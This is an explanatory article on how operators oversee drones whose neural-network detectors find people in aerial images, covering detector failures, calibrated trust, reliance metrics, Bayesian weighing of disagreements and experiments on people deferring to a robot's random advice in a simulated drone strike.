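# Trust and explanation in human oversight of drones that see with neural networks

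## How does a person oversee a drone that sees with a neural network?

A drone, or unmanned aerial vehicle, is an aircraft with no pilot on board. Farmers, builders, rescue services and armed forces fly drones largely for their camera images, and a single flight produces more pictures than anyone can study carefully. Many drone systems therefore use a neural network to find objects in the pictures. The network's makers adjust a very large number of internal weights until it marks the right objects in a collection of labelled example images, rather than writing rules that define what a person looks like from above. A network that turns camera or other sensor data into detections is called a *perception network*.

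An *operator* supervises one or more drones and can confirm, reject or override what they report or do. *AegisBench* (2026), a test of person detectors under disaster conditions, reports that emergency agencies already fly search patterns and run detectors over the footage, so that one operator can review ground that a team on foot would need days to walk.

A network processes the ten-thousandth picture exactly as it processed the first, whereas a person tires. But a person knows about scarecrows and abandoned jackets, and can ask what a shape is likely to be doing on a hillside. The difficulty comes with a *disagreement*, when the operator's judgement of the scene differs from the network's output. Either the network has detected something she overlooked or it has made a mistake, and she has to decide before anyone knows which. If she wrongly rejects a detection, the search misses a lost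 person, whereas accepting a false one sends a ground team on an hour's walk to a rock.

### From camera frame to decision

Barr, Levy and colleagues (2025), in *Advising Agent for Supporting Human-Multi-Drone Team Collaboration*, describe a search system in which a detection can be followed from start to finish. One operator supervises six drones searching for missing people in a simulated town. The map is divided into 25 to 50 sub-areas, and each drone sweeps its own in parallel strips, taking pictures in quick succession.

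Every picture goes through RetinaNet, a widely used detection network. RetinaNet draws a rectangle, the *bounding box*, around each object that may be a person and gives each box a *confidence score* between 0 and 1. Barr and colleagues first trained the network on HERIDAL, a set of aerial photographs from mountain search exercises. For this step, they followed *Rethinking Drone-Based Search and Rescue with Aerial Person Detection* (2021), which uses RetinaNet because it copes well with pictures that are almost all background. They then trained the network further on images from their simulator that they had labelled by hand.

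Two thresholds then determine what the drone does, a low one that Barr and colleagues call lc and a high one they call hc. Suppose the operator has set them at 0.40 and 0.70 (the figures are invented), and the camera passes over a dark shape beside a hedge.

- With a score of 0.25 the drone flies on. The operator receives no alert.
- With a score of 0.85 the drone stops, sends an alert that shows the score, and waits for the operator.
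- With a score of 0.55 the drone scans the surroundings of the shape again. Meanwhile it sends an alert with the score and a time limit, so that the operator can look if she has a moment. If the second scan lifts the score above 0.70, the alert becomes a high-confidence one and the drone waits; otherwise it drops the detection.

When the operator opens an alert, she can enlarge that drone's camera view and fly the drone by hand to get a better angle. She then approves or rejects the detection. She can also report a person the system did not flag. Barr and colleagues required her approval because their early tests produced many false alarms and many overlooked victims.

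Besides making that final click, the operator sets the thresholds, along with the drone's altitude and speed, in the five minutes before the search begins. A forest may need different values than a desert. If she sets lc low, the drone flags many bushes as possible people. Raising it filters out the bushes but also some of the people, and she won't learn which. The thresholds therefore determine in advance which disagreements she sees. Unprompted, participants in the experiments rarely changed them once the drones were in the air.

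### In the loop and on the loop

*Extending MAPE-K to support Human-Machine Teaming* (Cleland-Huang, Agrawal and colleagues, 2022) compares two forms of supervision that engineers distinguish. In a human-in-the-loop system, a person makes the decisions at key points. A human-on-the-loop system does its tasks independently while a person watches. A drone in the first kind of system acts only after its operator approves, while a drone in the second acts unless the operator stops it.

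Few real systems keep a person purely in the loop or purely on the loop. In the emergency-response system that Cleland-Huang and colleagues built, software on board each drone moves from task to task according to its own sensor data, but a person can take control with a handheld transmitter. The two-threshold scheme also mixes the two. The operator must approve a shape before it counts as a found person, but the drone needs no approval to fly past a shape that scored below lc, or to drop a weak detection after a second look. She is therefore in the loop for what the network finds but at best on the loop for what it discards, because she can object only if she spots the person herself in one of six small video images.

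### How perception networks fail

A *false alarm* is a box around something that is not a person, and a *miss* is a person without a box. Both occurred in the search for Patricia Wu-Murad, who disappeared in Japan. *Aerial Person Detection under Edge Constraints* (2026) reports that researchers ran two programs, one of them a detector trained on HERIDAL, over 18,759 frames from that search and got no useful lead from either. The detector labelled bushes, rocks and branches as people and missed members of the search team. Barr and colleagues point out that the tested models had done as well as the best in the literature on the benchmark images.

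Much of the gap between a network's performance on benchmarks and in the field comes from *domain shift*, a difference between the images used to train it and those it processes in use. A change in altitude alone can cause this. *Person Recognition in Aerial Surveillance* (2025), a survey of ten years of work, compares detectors on photographs taken at ground level and from the air. One well-known detector lost 50 per cent of its performance on the aerial photographs, and another lost 30 per cent.

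Bad weather can also make a detector fail. HERIDAL and SARD, the two standard image sets for aerial search, were both shot on calm, clear, well-lit days. *AegisBench* altered their test images in nine ways to imitate flood, wildfire, storm and earthquake, then ran three detectors of different design on them. The main failure was that detectors missed people they had found in the original images. When they still found the person, the box mostly stayed in the right place. *A ROS2 based Human-In-The-Loop Framework for UAV Search and Rescue Operations* (2026) reports something similar for software that reads arm signals from people on the ground. One version, which used ordinary colour video, read the direction correctly 80 per cent of the time in clear air, 77 per cent with visibility down to 20 metres, 24 per cent at 10 metres and never at 5 metres. False commands also fell, from 19 per cent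 to none. The fog was artificial, laid over real footage using estimated distances, so the exact figures may not hold outdoors. Both tests suggest that in bad weather the software more often fails to report anything than reports something wrong, which leaves the operator with no output to reject.

Sometimes the picture is poor. *Deep Learning-based Human Detection for UAVs with Optical and Infrared Cameras* (2020) reports a field test in which the drone's manoeuvres caused motion blur and sun-heated rocks cluttered the thermal image. The system detected just over 70 per cent of the people at least once and never detected the rest.

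An outright sensor fault is worse, because the software keeps working normally on a wrong input. Cleland-Huang and colleagues cite the crashes of Lion Air Flight 610 and Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302. In both, an automatic system acted on a wrong value for the angle of attack (the angle at which the wing meets the air) and pushed the nose down while the pilots struggled to pull it up. A drone's software can receive a bad reading just as easily, although the system on those airliners was not a perception network.

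Finally, someone may want the system to fail. Nguyen, Mai Xuan and colleagues (2026), in *Conversational versus Dashboard Explainable AI for UAV Intrusion Detection*, list attacks that a drone's open radio links expose it to, including spoofing, in which the attacker forges a signal, and replay, in which the attacker records a genuine signal and sends it again later. If the attacker replays video, the network and the operator both see genuine but outdated footage. Camouflage and decoys alter the scene itself, so the picture misleads even though the camera works and the data arrive intact.

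These failures look alike on the operator's screen, which shows her either a box with a score or no box. The network computes the score from the pixels with the same arithmetic for every picture, and an ordinary detector has no separate step that measures how far a new picture is from the training images. A warm rock of the right shape can therefore score as high as a hiker. When the network misses a person, it outputs no box or score, just as it would for empty ground.

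A good test record is not enough either. Cancro, Pan and Foulds (2022) observe in *Tell Me Something That Will Help Me Trust You* that a supervisor who knows a system is 99 per cent accurate still cannot tell whether the case before her is the one in a hundred it gets wrong, or whether it resembles the test cases at all. They consider a high confidence score useless when the input probably lies outside what the system was trained on. Engineers can measure how often detections with a score of 0.9 prove right, but that rate is an average over a set of test images and may not apply to the image the operator is looking at, for example if there is smoke in it.

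### Trust and reliance

Since the output does not reveal its own errors, much depends on the operator's attitude toward it. *Trust* is the operator's attitude that the system will help in an uncertain and risky situation. *Reliance* is her behavior, meaning whether she follows the output. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, take both definitions from older research on automation and note that either can occur without the other. An operator who has little trust in her detector may still send a team to every alert, because an unnecessary walk does less harm than an overlooked casualty. An operator who trusts her detector may reject a box around a boulder that she inspected a minute ago.

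*Calibrated trust* rises and falls with the system's reliability in current conditions. The idea goes back to Bonnie Muir, who wrote in 1987 that a supervisor must learn to trust a machine as much as it deserves and use it accordingly. A detector that deserves trust over a meadow at noon may deserve very little over the same meadow in smoke. Mehrotra, Degachi and colleagues (2023), in *A Systematic Review on Fostering Appropriate Trust in Human-AI Interaction*, trace the research back to the 1980s, when investigators of accidents and control rooms found that some people trusted automation too much and others too little. They also find that the field has yet to agree on a definition.

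*Automation bias* means following a system's wrong output, or missing what the system failed to report. Such misses are the more important problem in aerial search because of how detectors behave in bad weather. *Algorithm aversion* means rejecting an output even though it is right, or even though the system is more reliable than the alternative. Cancro and colleagues give an example of automation bias in which operators accepted a Patriot missile system's course of action, and it shot down a Royal Air Force jet. For algorithm aversion, they cite an estimate that American judges would have detained 41.9 per cent fewer people before trial, with no more crime, if they had agreed with an algorithm on which defendants would fail to appear in court.

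One way to try to avoid both errors is to always follow whichever is more accurate on average, the person or the machine. According to Schemmer and colleagues, whether this rule is best depends on the machine's errors. If they are random, no one can tell a wrong output from a right one, and the rule is the best available. If some are systematic, a person may learn to recognise them, and judging case by case can then be more accurate than either the person or the machine alone. Many of the errors described above have a pattern, such as those caused by branches that resemble limbs or rocks that hold the afternoon's heat, so the operator's case-by-case judgement is at least worth having, though one has to measure how good it is.

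### How to score a disagreement

The method of Schemmer and colleagues has three steps. A person judges a case alone, then sees the machine's advice, then gives a final answer. They leave out the cases in which the first judgement and the advice coincide, because nobody can tell there whether the person relied on the machine or on herself. When the two differ on a yes-or-no question, such as whether a picture contains a person, exactly one of them is right, and four outcomes remain:

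- The advice is right and the operator follows it. She corrects her own error.
- The advice is right and she rejects it. This is *under-reliance*.
- The advice is wrong and she follows it. This is *over-reliance*, and she has given up a correct answer.
- The advice is wrong and she rejects it. She keeps her correct answer.

Two rates summarise the outcomes over many cases. *Relative AI reliance*, or RAIR, is the share of the operator's initial errors that she corrects when the advice is right. *Relative self-reliance*, or RSR, is the share of her initially correct answers that she keeps when the advice is wrong:

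RAIR = errors corrected after right advice ÷ all initial errors that met right advice

RSR = correct answers kept against wrong advice ÷ all initially correct answers that met wrong advice

Both run from 0 to 1, and 1 is best. An invented example shows what they add to simpler measures. Three operators each judge the same 100 pictures. Alone, each operator gets 80 right and the network gets 85. For each operator, she and the network are both right from the start on 70 pictures and both wrong on 5, and she doesn't change her mind about any of those 75. On another 15 pictures only the network is right at first, and on the remaining 10 only the operator is.

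| | Operator A | Operator B | Operator C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right advice followed (of 15) | 13 | 6 | 15 |
| Right advice rejected (of 15) | 2 | 9 | 0 |
| Wrong advice followed (of 10) | 2 | 9 | 10 |
| Wrong advice rejected (of 10) | 8 | 1 | 0 |
| Final answers that match the network (of 100) | 90 | 90 | 100 |
| Trust rating (1 to 7) | 5 | 6 | 7 |
| RAIR | 0.87 | 0.40 | 1.00 |
| RSR | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.00 |
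| Final answers that are correct (of 100) | 91 | 77 | 85 |

A and B agree with the network equally often, but A ends with 91 correct answers and B with 77, which is fewer than B had before she saw any advice. C trusts the network most and always agrees with it, so her own eyesight contributes nothing. Schemmer and colleagues call reliance appropriate only when person and machine together do better than either alone, and only A meets that standard.

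The two rates need to be read together. An operator who follows the network in 60 per cent of disagreements without looking at the picture will score, on average, 0.60 on RAIR and 0.40 on RSR. Whatever percentage she picks, the two add up to about 1, so only a sum above 1 suggests that she can tell good advice from bad. The sum is sometimes barely higher than that. When Schemmer and colleagues asked 100 people to tell genuine hotel reviews from fake ones using advice without explanations, RAIR was 0.30 and RSR 0.72, a sum of 1.02. A change in the display can also raise one rate while lowering the other. In *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024), explanations that showed examples raised RAIR but lowered RSR.

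Agreement also diverged from good judgement in a real experiment. Nguyen and colleagues had 57 people with some background in AI check 20 alerts about possible cyberattacks on drones, using network and flight data rather than camera images. The researchers chose the alerts so that the detection system was right on 14 and wrong on 6. People who saw only the system's verdict agreed with it in the end 74 per cent of the time. With a chat program that explained the verdicts, agreement rose to 89 per cent. The system was right on only 70 per cent of the alerts, so some of that agreement had to be with wrong verdicts, and RSR fell from 0.57 to 0.11. Trust ratings did not reveal the problem, as they were nearly the same for the chat program (4.23) and a dashboard of charts (4.20), although RSR with the dashboard was 0.29. Accuracy still improved, from 62 per cent with the verdict alone to 71 per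 cent with the chat program, even though participants lost most of their ability to resist wrong verdicts. Each person saw only six wrong verdicts, so the individual rates are coarse, but a fall in RSR of that size is hard to attribute to chance.

Researchers have been slow to give up the simpler measures. In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, Raees and Papangelis (2026) reviewed 22 experiments that set out to measure appropriate reliance, and 10 of them used RAIR. Eight also counted how often people agreed with the machine, and eight counted how often people switched to its answer. Raees and Papangelis note that neither count shows whether the machine was right.

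RAIR and RSR both leave out the five pictures that the operator and the network each got wrong, and in a search those may be the people nobody finds. Both rates can also be calculated only if the person first makes a judgement without the machine. Most of the experiments in the review asked for one, but in the system of Barr and colleagues, the operator opens an alert that already shows the network's confidence score, so she has no chance to form her own view first.

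## When the network and the operator disagree, which is more likely to be right?

When an operator in flight disagrees with the network, she does not know the right answer, so she has to estimate which of them is probably right from what she knows about the terrain, the network and her own eyesight. Much depends on why they disagree, because the same box around the same patch of scrub can deserve a close look in one case and none in another.

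### Why the two differ

The network may have information that the operator lacks. *Aerial Person Detection under Edge Constraints* describes a search drone that combines thermal images from many points along its path, so that the leaves of a forest blur out and a warm body beneath them remains visible. In 17 field experiments, the drone found 38 of 42 hidden people and raised one false alert. It flew slowly, at about 35 metres, over people who kept still, and the experiments did not cover flights at 100 metres or more. An operator who looked at a single colour frame from such a flight would see treetops, and her failure to spot anyone would be very weak evidence that nobody was there. A network can also use more frames than a person who studies one still. When the researchers gave their own thermal detector a short memory of earlier frames, false alarms fell from 0.20 to 0.11 per frame. Sometimes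 the operator knows more, for instance because a colleague has just radioed that he left his rucksack by the wall.

The operator and the network may also have the same picture but weigh it differently. *Combining Human Predictions with Model Probabilities via Confusion Matrices and Calibration* (2021) builds on evidence that people and networks make different types of errors when classifying images. It shows that combining the two can be more accurate than using either alone, even if the network is less accurate than the person. In *Human and AI Perceptual Differences in Image Classification Errors* (2023), networks agreed with each other more often than with people, although they had not all learned from the same examples. A human second opinion is therefore more useful than its accuracy alone would suggest.

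Finally, the network may be faulty or outside its training conditions. In *AegisBench*, all three detectors found nobody when the light was cut to less than a twentieth of the original, roughly a dim dusk. This kind of failure produces hardly any disagreements with the operator. Glare produces many more, since simulated sun glint on water raised one detector's false alarms from 33 to 655 on the same set of test images.

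### What a lone detection is worth

Bayes' rule combines these considerations into a probability. It compares how often the evidence would appear if a person were there with how often it would appear if nobody were, and weights the comparison by how common people are. The figures in the following example are illustrative.

Suppose that 5 per cent of scenes contain a person. The operator detects 80 per cent of the people and raises a false alarm in 5 per cent of the empty scenes. The network detects 90 per cent and raises a false alarm in 10 per cent. If only the network reports a person, the chance that one is there is

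(0.05 × 0.90 × 0.20) ÷ (0.05 × 0.90 × 0.20 + 0.95 × 0.10 × 0.95) ≈ 0.09

Counting scenes makes the result less surprising. Among 1,000 scenes, 50 contain a person. The operator overlooks 10 of those people, and the network reports 9 of the 10. The operator correctly sees no one in about 902 of the 950 empty scenes, but the network raises a false alarm in about 90 of those 902. The network therefore reports a person where the operator does not in about 99 scenes, and 9 of those reports are correct. Although the network finds more people than the operator does, it is wrong in ten out of eleven of these disagreements.

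When the operator reports a person and the network reports none, the chance that she is right is again about 9 per cent. So with these figures, whichever of them reports *nobody* is usually right when they disagree. When both report a person, the chance that someone is there is 88 per cent.

The answer changes with the conditions:

| Conditions | Operator: detections / false alarms | Network: detections / false alarms | Chance of a person if only the network reports one |
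|---|---|---|---|
| Clear view | 80% / 5% | 90% / 10% | 9% |
| Haze hinders the operator only | 40% / 5% | 90% / 10% | 23% |
| Haze hinders both | 40% / 5% | 40% / 10% | 12% |
| Trees hide everything from the operator, but not from a thermal network | 0% / 0% | 90% / 10% | 32% |
| Domain shift in the network | 80% / 5% | 50% / 40% | 1.4% |

An operator looking through haze should give more credit to a detection she can't confirm by eye, provided the haze hasn't also impaired the network. That is a lot to assume with an ordinary colour camera. In the thickest simulated smoke of *AegisBench*, the three detectors found between 30 and 39 per cent of the people in one image set, down from nearly 90 per cent in clear air. When trees block her view, the operator's failure to see anyone carries no information, so she has only the network's record to go on. Domain shift should make her give a detection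 less credit, because if a network reports people in 40 per cent of empty scenes, one more report is almost no evidence that someone is there.

Real detectors can produce a larger share of false alarms than the invented one. In *Visual-Based Person Detection for Search-and-Rescue with UAS*, Gotovac, Zelenika and colleagues (2020) staged searches in rocky Herzegovinian country and ran their network over 203 photographs with 31 people in them. It found 28 of the 31 but also drew 370 false boxes, so about 7 per cent of its boxes were right. Participants who searched without its help found 66 per cent of the people, and 53 per cent of their marks were right. In the invented example, 32 per cent of the network's reports and 46 per cent of the operator's are right before the two are compared. The comparison with the study is loose, since Gotovac and colleagues counted boxes rather than scenes,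 but it suggests that 9 per cent may be too high a figure for a lone detection.

An operator also cannot assume that a false-alarm rate measured at one location will hold at another. *Aerial Person Detection under Edge Constraints* set a standard detector's threshold at one location and applied it unchanged at others, where false alarms ran at 1.7 to 3.4 times the target rate. If the invented network's 10 per cent false-alarm rate rose by those factors, the chance that a lone detection is correct would fall from 9 per cent to between 3 and 6 per cent.

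### Why a small chance can justify a second look

Every lone detection in the table is probably false, but an operator would be wrong to ignore them all, because missing a person does far more harm than taking an unnecessary second look. A second look is justified when the chance that a person is there, multiplied by the harm of a miss, exceeds the harm of looking again. At a 9 per cent chance, a miss must be more than about 11 times as harmful as a look. At 1.4 per cent, it must be more than about 73 times as harmful, a threshold that the loss of a human life still easily exceeds if the look takes seconds.

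*Psych-Occlusion* (2024), a study of how people search aerial pictures, estimates that a person needs 18 seconds to scan 2,500 square metres filmed from 30 metres up. If each of the 1,000 scenes covers that much ground, the operator would need half an hour to recheck the 99 lone detections, which include nine people she had overlooked. With the domain-shifted network, she would need nearly two hours to recheck 366 lone detections, which include only five people she had overlooked. Each check might still be worth 18 seconds, but during a search she could otherwise spend that time on ground that nobody has examined yet.

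This arithmetic assumes that the second look shows whether a person is there. If the operator looks at the same hazy picture again, she may well miss the same person again, which makes the second look less valuable. A probability that justifies 18 seconds of attention also may not justify an hour's walk by a ground team. Other checks can raise or lower that probability with more effort than a second look but less than the walk.

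### When repeated disagreement points to a fault

The calculations so far assume that the operator knows whether the network is working. Usually she has to infer this, and its disagreements with her are evidence. With the invented figures, a working network disagrees with her in about 14.6 per cent of scenes, counting both directions. The domain-shifted network, with a 50 per cent detection rate and a 40 per cent false-alarm rate, disagrees in about 41.5 per cent. Each disagreement therefore multiplies the odds that the network is broken by 41.5 ÷ 14.6, or about 2.8.

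Suppose that before the flight she puts the chance of such a fault at 2 per cent. Three disagreements in a row raise it to about 32 per cent, and five raise it to about 79 per cent. An agreement lowers it, but by less, so it takes nearly three agreements to cancel one disagreement. Almost all of the evidence for a fault comes from scenes in which only the network reports a person, because the broken network does that nearly four times as often as the working one. Scenes in which only the operator reports a person are about equally common with either network.

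These multiplications are valid only if each disagreement is independent evidence, and disagreements over successive video frames are not. *Aerial Person Detection under Edge Constraints* notes that aerial frames taken seconds apart are near-duplicates. A network that mistakes a boulder for a person in one frame will probably do so in the next four. Those five disagreements amount to little more than one, which would raise the chance of a fault from 2 per cent to about 5 per cent, rather than the 79 per cent that five independent disagreements would give. Disagreements in separate scenes may also share a cause, for example if the boulders on a slope have similar shapes and are lit from the same side. An operator counting disagreements should count those about different objects, preferably on different ground.

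The operator may also be the one at fault. If tiredness or worry raised her false alarm rate from 5 to 20 per cent, she would disagree with a network that was working normally in 26 per cent of scenes. These disagreements would look like evidence against the network, but in most of them she alone would have reported seeing someone.

This test cannot detect a blind network, meaning one that reports nothing, as in the low-light trials. Such a network disagrees with the operator only when she reports a person herself, which happens in 8.75 per cent of scenes. A working network disagrees with her more often, so an operator who took agreement as a sign that the network was working would trust a blind one more. The absence of reports is better evidence. The working network in the example reports something, rightly or wrongly, in 14 per cent of scenes, so 30 different scenes without a report would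 raise the probability that the network is blind from 2 per cent to about 65 per cent.

Both calculations assume that, whether or not a person is there, the operator's errors are independent of the network's. *Human-AI Teaming Through the Lens of Calibration* (2026) identifies the same assumption in a published rule for combining a person's label with a network's output. In practice, a scarecrow may fool both the operator and the network. If every object that fooled the operator also fooled the network, the chance of a person when both report one would drop from 88 to 43 per cent. According to *Bayesian Classifier Fusion with an Explicit Model of Correlation* (2021), combining two perfectly correlated classifiers should not reduce uncertainty at all. Shared misses are harder to notice because they look like agreement. At dusk, both may find nobody in scene after scene, but their agreement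 is no evidence that the hillside is empty or that the network works.

### How much the operator adds

If an operator gives a network the weight it deserves, a very good network leaves her little to decide. Douer and Meyer (2018), in *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*, propose a way to measure how much. They call the automation's classification Y and the person's decision X, and define her share of responsibility as

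H(X | Y) ÷ H(X)

H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty. H(X) measures how hard the person's decisions are to predict, and H(X | Y) measures how hard they are to predict once the automation's output is known. The share is 0 for an operator who always copies the output, because the output predicts her decisions completely, and 1 for an operator whose decisions bear no relation to it.

This is causal responsibility, which does not distinguish good influence from bad. Operators A and B in the earlier table agreed with the network equally often. If the network reported a person in half of the pictures, and each operator overruled its "person" and "no person" reports equally often, both operators have a responsibility share of 0.47, although only A could tell the network's good advice from its bad.

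Douer and Meyer apply the measure to an automated weapon that classifies objects as targets and leaves the final decision to a person. They define each party's *sensitivity* as the difference between the average signal from a target and the average signal from anything else, divided by the spread of those signals. When the automation is more than twice as sensitive as the person, a perfectly rational person's share falls below 20 per cent; at more than three times it is close to zero. If time pressure is ignored, the result is the same whether she must approve each action or can only stop it. Her share rises if she and the designers disagree about how bad each kind of error is, for example because she considers a false alarm far worse than they do. Douer and Meyer conclude that requiring a human in the loop does not ensure that the human has much effect.

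The conclusion follows from the model, but the model assumes that the person knows how good the automation is and that the person and the automation rely on uncorrelated information. Neither assumption is safe when a drone whose network was trained on green hills flies over burnt forest. A share of 10 per cent may be ideal while the network works, but disastrous an hour later when the drone is in smoke.

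In *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* (2019), Douer and Meyer compared the model with the behaviour of 60 students. The students played quality inspectors and judged from the height of a rectangle whether an item was defective, while a red or green light showed an automatic system's verdict. The researchers varied how hard the heights were to tell apart and how accurate the light was. In three of the four combinations, the students' share of responsibility was within 13 percentage points of the optimum. When the task was hard and the light was accurate, their share was 46 per cent instead of the optimal 12, and they did worse than they would have by always following the light. Conditions were much more favourable than in a search, because the students learned after every trial whether they had been right, and the light's accuracy never changed within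 a series.

*Causal Responsibility Attribution for Human-AI Collaboration* (2024) assesses responsibility by how many more wrong decisions a human-AI system makes than a person working alone. In the system it analyses, the model's confident outputs become final decisions and only uncertain ones go to a human reviewer. The reviewer therefore cannot correct the model's confident errors, however good her judgement. The two-threshold search drone has a similar gap, but for low scores.

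### Disagreement as an alarm

An operator can compare her judgement with the network's only in scenes she examines, but a second network's output can be compared with the first's in every scene. In *Arguing Machines*, Fridman, Ding and colleagues (2017) pair a system whose workings are unknown with another trained separately for the same task, and bring in a human whenever the two disagree.

They first tried this on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs of everyday objects. The main network's first choice of label was wrong for 25.2 per cent of the pictures. The two networks disagreed on 23.3 per cent, and if a person had labelled all of those correctly, the error would have fallen to 10.7 per cent. Giving the person the same number of randomly chosen pictures would have reduced it only to 19.3 per cent, so disagreement was much better than chance at identifying the pictures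 that needed help.

However, no people took part, and Fridman and colleagues assumed that the human answer was always right. If people got a fifth of the disputed pictures wrong, the error rate would be about 15 per cent instead of 10.7. The 10.7 per cent are pictures to which both networks gave the same wrong label. They made up more than two-fifths of the main network's errors, and no alarm based on disagreement could have caught them.

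The other test concerned Tesla's Autopilot, which steers a car within its lane. Fridman and colleagues trained their own steering network on recordings from 420 hours of Autopilot driving. They added up the difference between its steering angles and Autopilot's over one second, and tested whether a large difference predicted that Autopilot would hand back control, or the driver would take it, within the next five seconds. The prediction was right 90.4 per cent of the time. But the test used equal numbers of moments before a handover and moments of ordinary driving, whereas handovers are rare on a real road. If one moment in a hundred preceded a handover (again an invented figure) and the error rate were the same for both kinds of moment, about 9 per cent of the warnings would be right. The same arithmetic applied to the lone detection on the hillside, and here too a warning can be worth a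 glance even if it is probably wrong.

Search drones can make more modest use of a second network. In *Aerial Person Detection under Edge Constraints*, the drone sent the 16 most promising pieces of each frame to a larger network on the ground, which rescored them. The share of people found rose from 44.9 to 53.7 per cent, with no clear change in false alarms. The ground network could not find anyone outside those 16 pieces, and both networks relied on the same camera, so neither could use detail that the lens did not resolve.

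### Checks that tell the causes apart

When the network has a thermal channel, the operator should look at the thermal picture first. If it shows a warm, body-sized shape, that may settle the disagreement, because the network had better information than she did. If she already has the same picture the network used and still sees a bush, she needs new evidence about the scene or about the network.

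Viewing the spot from a new angle gives the operator more evidence, because shadows shift and a branch stops lining up with a rock, while a person still looks like a person. If the two views were independent, a second detection by the working network would raise the chance of a person from 9 to 47 per cent, and no second detection would lower it to about 1 per cent. Real views are only partly independent, so the true changes are smaller. With the domain-shifted network, a second detection would raise the chance only from 1.4 to 1.7 per cent. Circling the spot is therefore a good way to resolve a disagreement with a working network, but it reveals little when the network is broken unless the operator judges the new view herself.

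Another sensor helps if it fails for different reasons than the first. A thermal camera can distinguish a sleeping hiker from an abandoned jacket on a cool night, but Gotovac and colleagues consider it unsuitable for Mediterranean summers, when the ground is as hot as the people on it. *AegisBench* recommends measuring ambient light on board because its detectors failed completely in darkness. A light meter can warn the operator of that condition without relying on the network to detect its own failure.

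A known target tests the network directly. If a member of the ground team stands in view and the network draws no box, the operator knows the network is wrong. In the running example, a miss of this kind multiplies the odds of a fault by five, compared with 2.8 for an ordinary disagreement. Three such misses at different spots would raise the chance of a fault from 2 to about 72 per cent. The search for Patricia Wu-Murad included an accidental test of this kind, when the detector missed members of the search team. Operators can test for false alarms in the same way, using ground that the team has just walked and found empty.

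A test target has to resemble the person the team is looking for. *Aerial Person Detection under Edge Constraints* reports that, from 117 metres, a standard detector ranked a volunteer walking along a trail among its top 16 detections in up to 92 per cent of frames. For a volunteer who kept still in earth-coloured clothes, the figure never exceeded 7.5 per cent. A colleague walking around and waving in a bright vest may therefore confirm that the camera and software are running, but a team searching for an injured hiker should ask him to take off the vest and lie down.

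## What do people do when the machine contradicts them?

An operator who weighed each disagreement properly would sometimes change her answer and sometimes keep it. Several experiments measured how often people do each by having participants commit to an answer before seeing a contrary opinion. The results seem to conflict. Students and online volunteers usually gave way when a robot contradicted them, even though the robot was guessing, whereas Israeli military personnel were reluctant to accept an AI system's recommendations. None of these participants worked with a real drone detector, and only some could check the advice.

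### Random advice about a simulated drone strike

In *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024), 135 students supervised a simulated armed drone on 12 flights. At each destination, a student saw eight grey aerial pictures of buildings for 0.65 seconds each. Four were marked with a tick for enemies and four with a tilde for civilians. One picture then reappeared without its symbol, and the student had to say which it had carried.

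The participant answered and rated her confidence from 0 to 100. A humanoid robot then gave its opinion, and she answered and rated her confidence again before deciding whether to fire a missile. To make her take the task seriously, the researchers had shown her pictures of children and of the damage from a drone strike, and had explained that sparing enemies would also lead to civilian deaths. The robot told her that it was programmed to process such images but could make mistakes, and that the decisions were hers. In fact, it did not process the images. It disagreed with her first answer in half of the trials, whether that answer was right or wrong, so she would have done best to ignore it.

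The students' first answers were right 72.1 per cent of the time. When the robot disagreed, they switched in 58.3 per cent of cases, and their accuracy in those trials fell to 53.8 per cent. When it agreed, they switched in only 1.2 per cent. In 61.9 per cent of disagreements, the student's decision about the missile contradicted her first identification, and she fired at people she had taken for civilians or spared people she had taken for enemies. The robot commented again just before that decision and repeated its objection if she had kept her answer, which may be why this figure is slightly higher than the 58.3 per cent for switched answers.

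These percentages also allow a rough estimate of RAIR and RSR, the two rates that separate good reliance from bad. Suppose the students' first answers were as accurate in the disagreement trials as they were overall. Of 100 disagreements, they began with the right answer in about 72 and ended with it in about 54, a net loss of 18. They switched in about 58, so about 38 switches must have replaced a right answer with a wrong one, and about 20 a wrong answer with a right one. The students therefore kept 47 per cent of their correct answers against wrong advice (RSR 0.47) and corrected 72 per cent of their errors after right advice (RAIR 0.72). The two rates add up to 1.19, which suggests that the students could tell good advice from bad to some extent. But they still lost more right answers than they gained by following the robot, because they were usually right at first and so it contradicted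 right answers far more often than wrong ones.

Holbrook and colleagues repeated the experiment online with 423 American adults, who deferred even more, switching in 67.3 per cent of disagreements. Their accuracy fell from 65.0 to 41.3 per cent, which is worse than chance. An adviser that guesses can have this effect. If a person is right 65 per cent of the time, such an adviser is right in only 35 per cent of the cases where it contradicts her, so the more often she gives way, the closer her accuracy in those cases comes to 35 per cent.

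For this second experiment, the estimated RAIR is 0.62 and the estimated RSR is 0.30. Their sum is below 1, which would mean that people gave up right answers slightly more readily than wrong ones. But a statistical analysis in the same paper found that people were less likely to switch when their first answer was right. The estimates for both experiments are only approximate, because the initial accuracy in the disagreement trials may have differed from the overall figure.

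The robot's appearance made little difference. In the first experiment, some students faced a life-sized robot and others a projection of it, and both groups deferred equally. In the second, people switched in 67.9 per cent of disagreements with the animated humanoid, 68.9 per cent with a box of cameras that spoke the same lines, and 65.1 per cent with a similar box that, once the flights began, only displayed "enemy" or "ally" as text. The text-only box is the closest of the three to a perception network that labels a shape on a screen.

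### Why people gave way

Participants who were unsure of their first answer were more likely to abandon it. In the first experiment, students who kept their answer despite the robot's disagreement had rated their confidence at 66 on average, and those who switched had rated it at 49. In the second, the averages were 67 and 50. Confidence was a somewhat useful guide, since people were less sure when they were wrong.

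However, the robot's answer also changed students' confidence. When it agreed with them, their confidence rose by about 16 points in both experiments, although its agreement was as uninformative as its disagreement. When it disagreed, those who kept their own answer lost about 9 points. Those who switched ended at 48, almost where they had started, so they adopted the robot's answer without becoming convinced of it. A supervisor reading a drone's log can't tell from an operator's approval whether she recognised a person in the picture or merely doubted her own judgement.

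Participants who considered the robot intelligent were also more likely to defer to it. Holbrook and colleagues take this as evidence that people switched because they believed the robot was competent, not only out of politeness or obedience. This is reasonable evidence, but participants rated the robot after the task, and someone who had just deferred to it six times had a reason to think it intelligent. In the second experiment, people also rated how well they and the robot could do this particular task, on a scale from 1 to 5. They gave the robot 3.78 and themselves 2.85.

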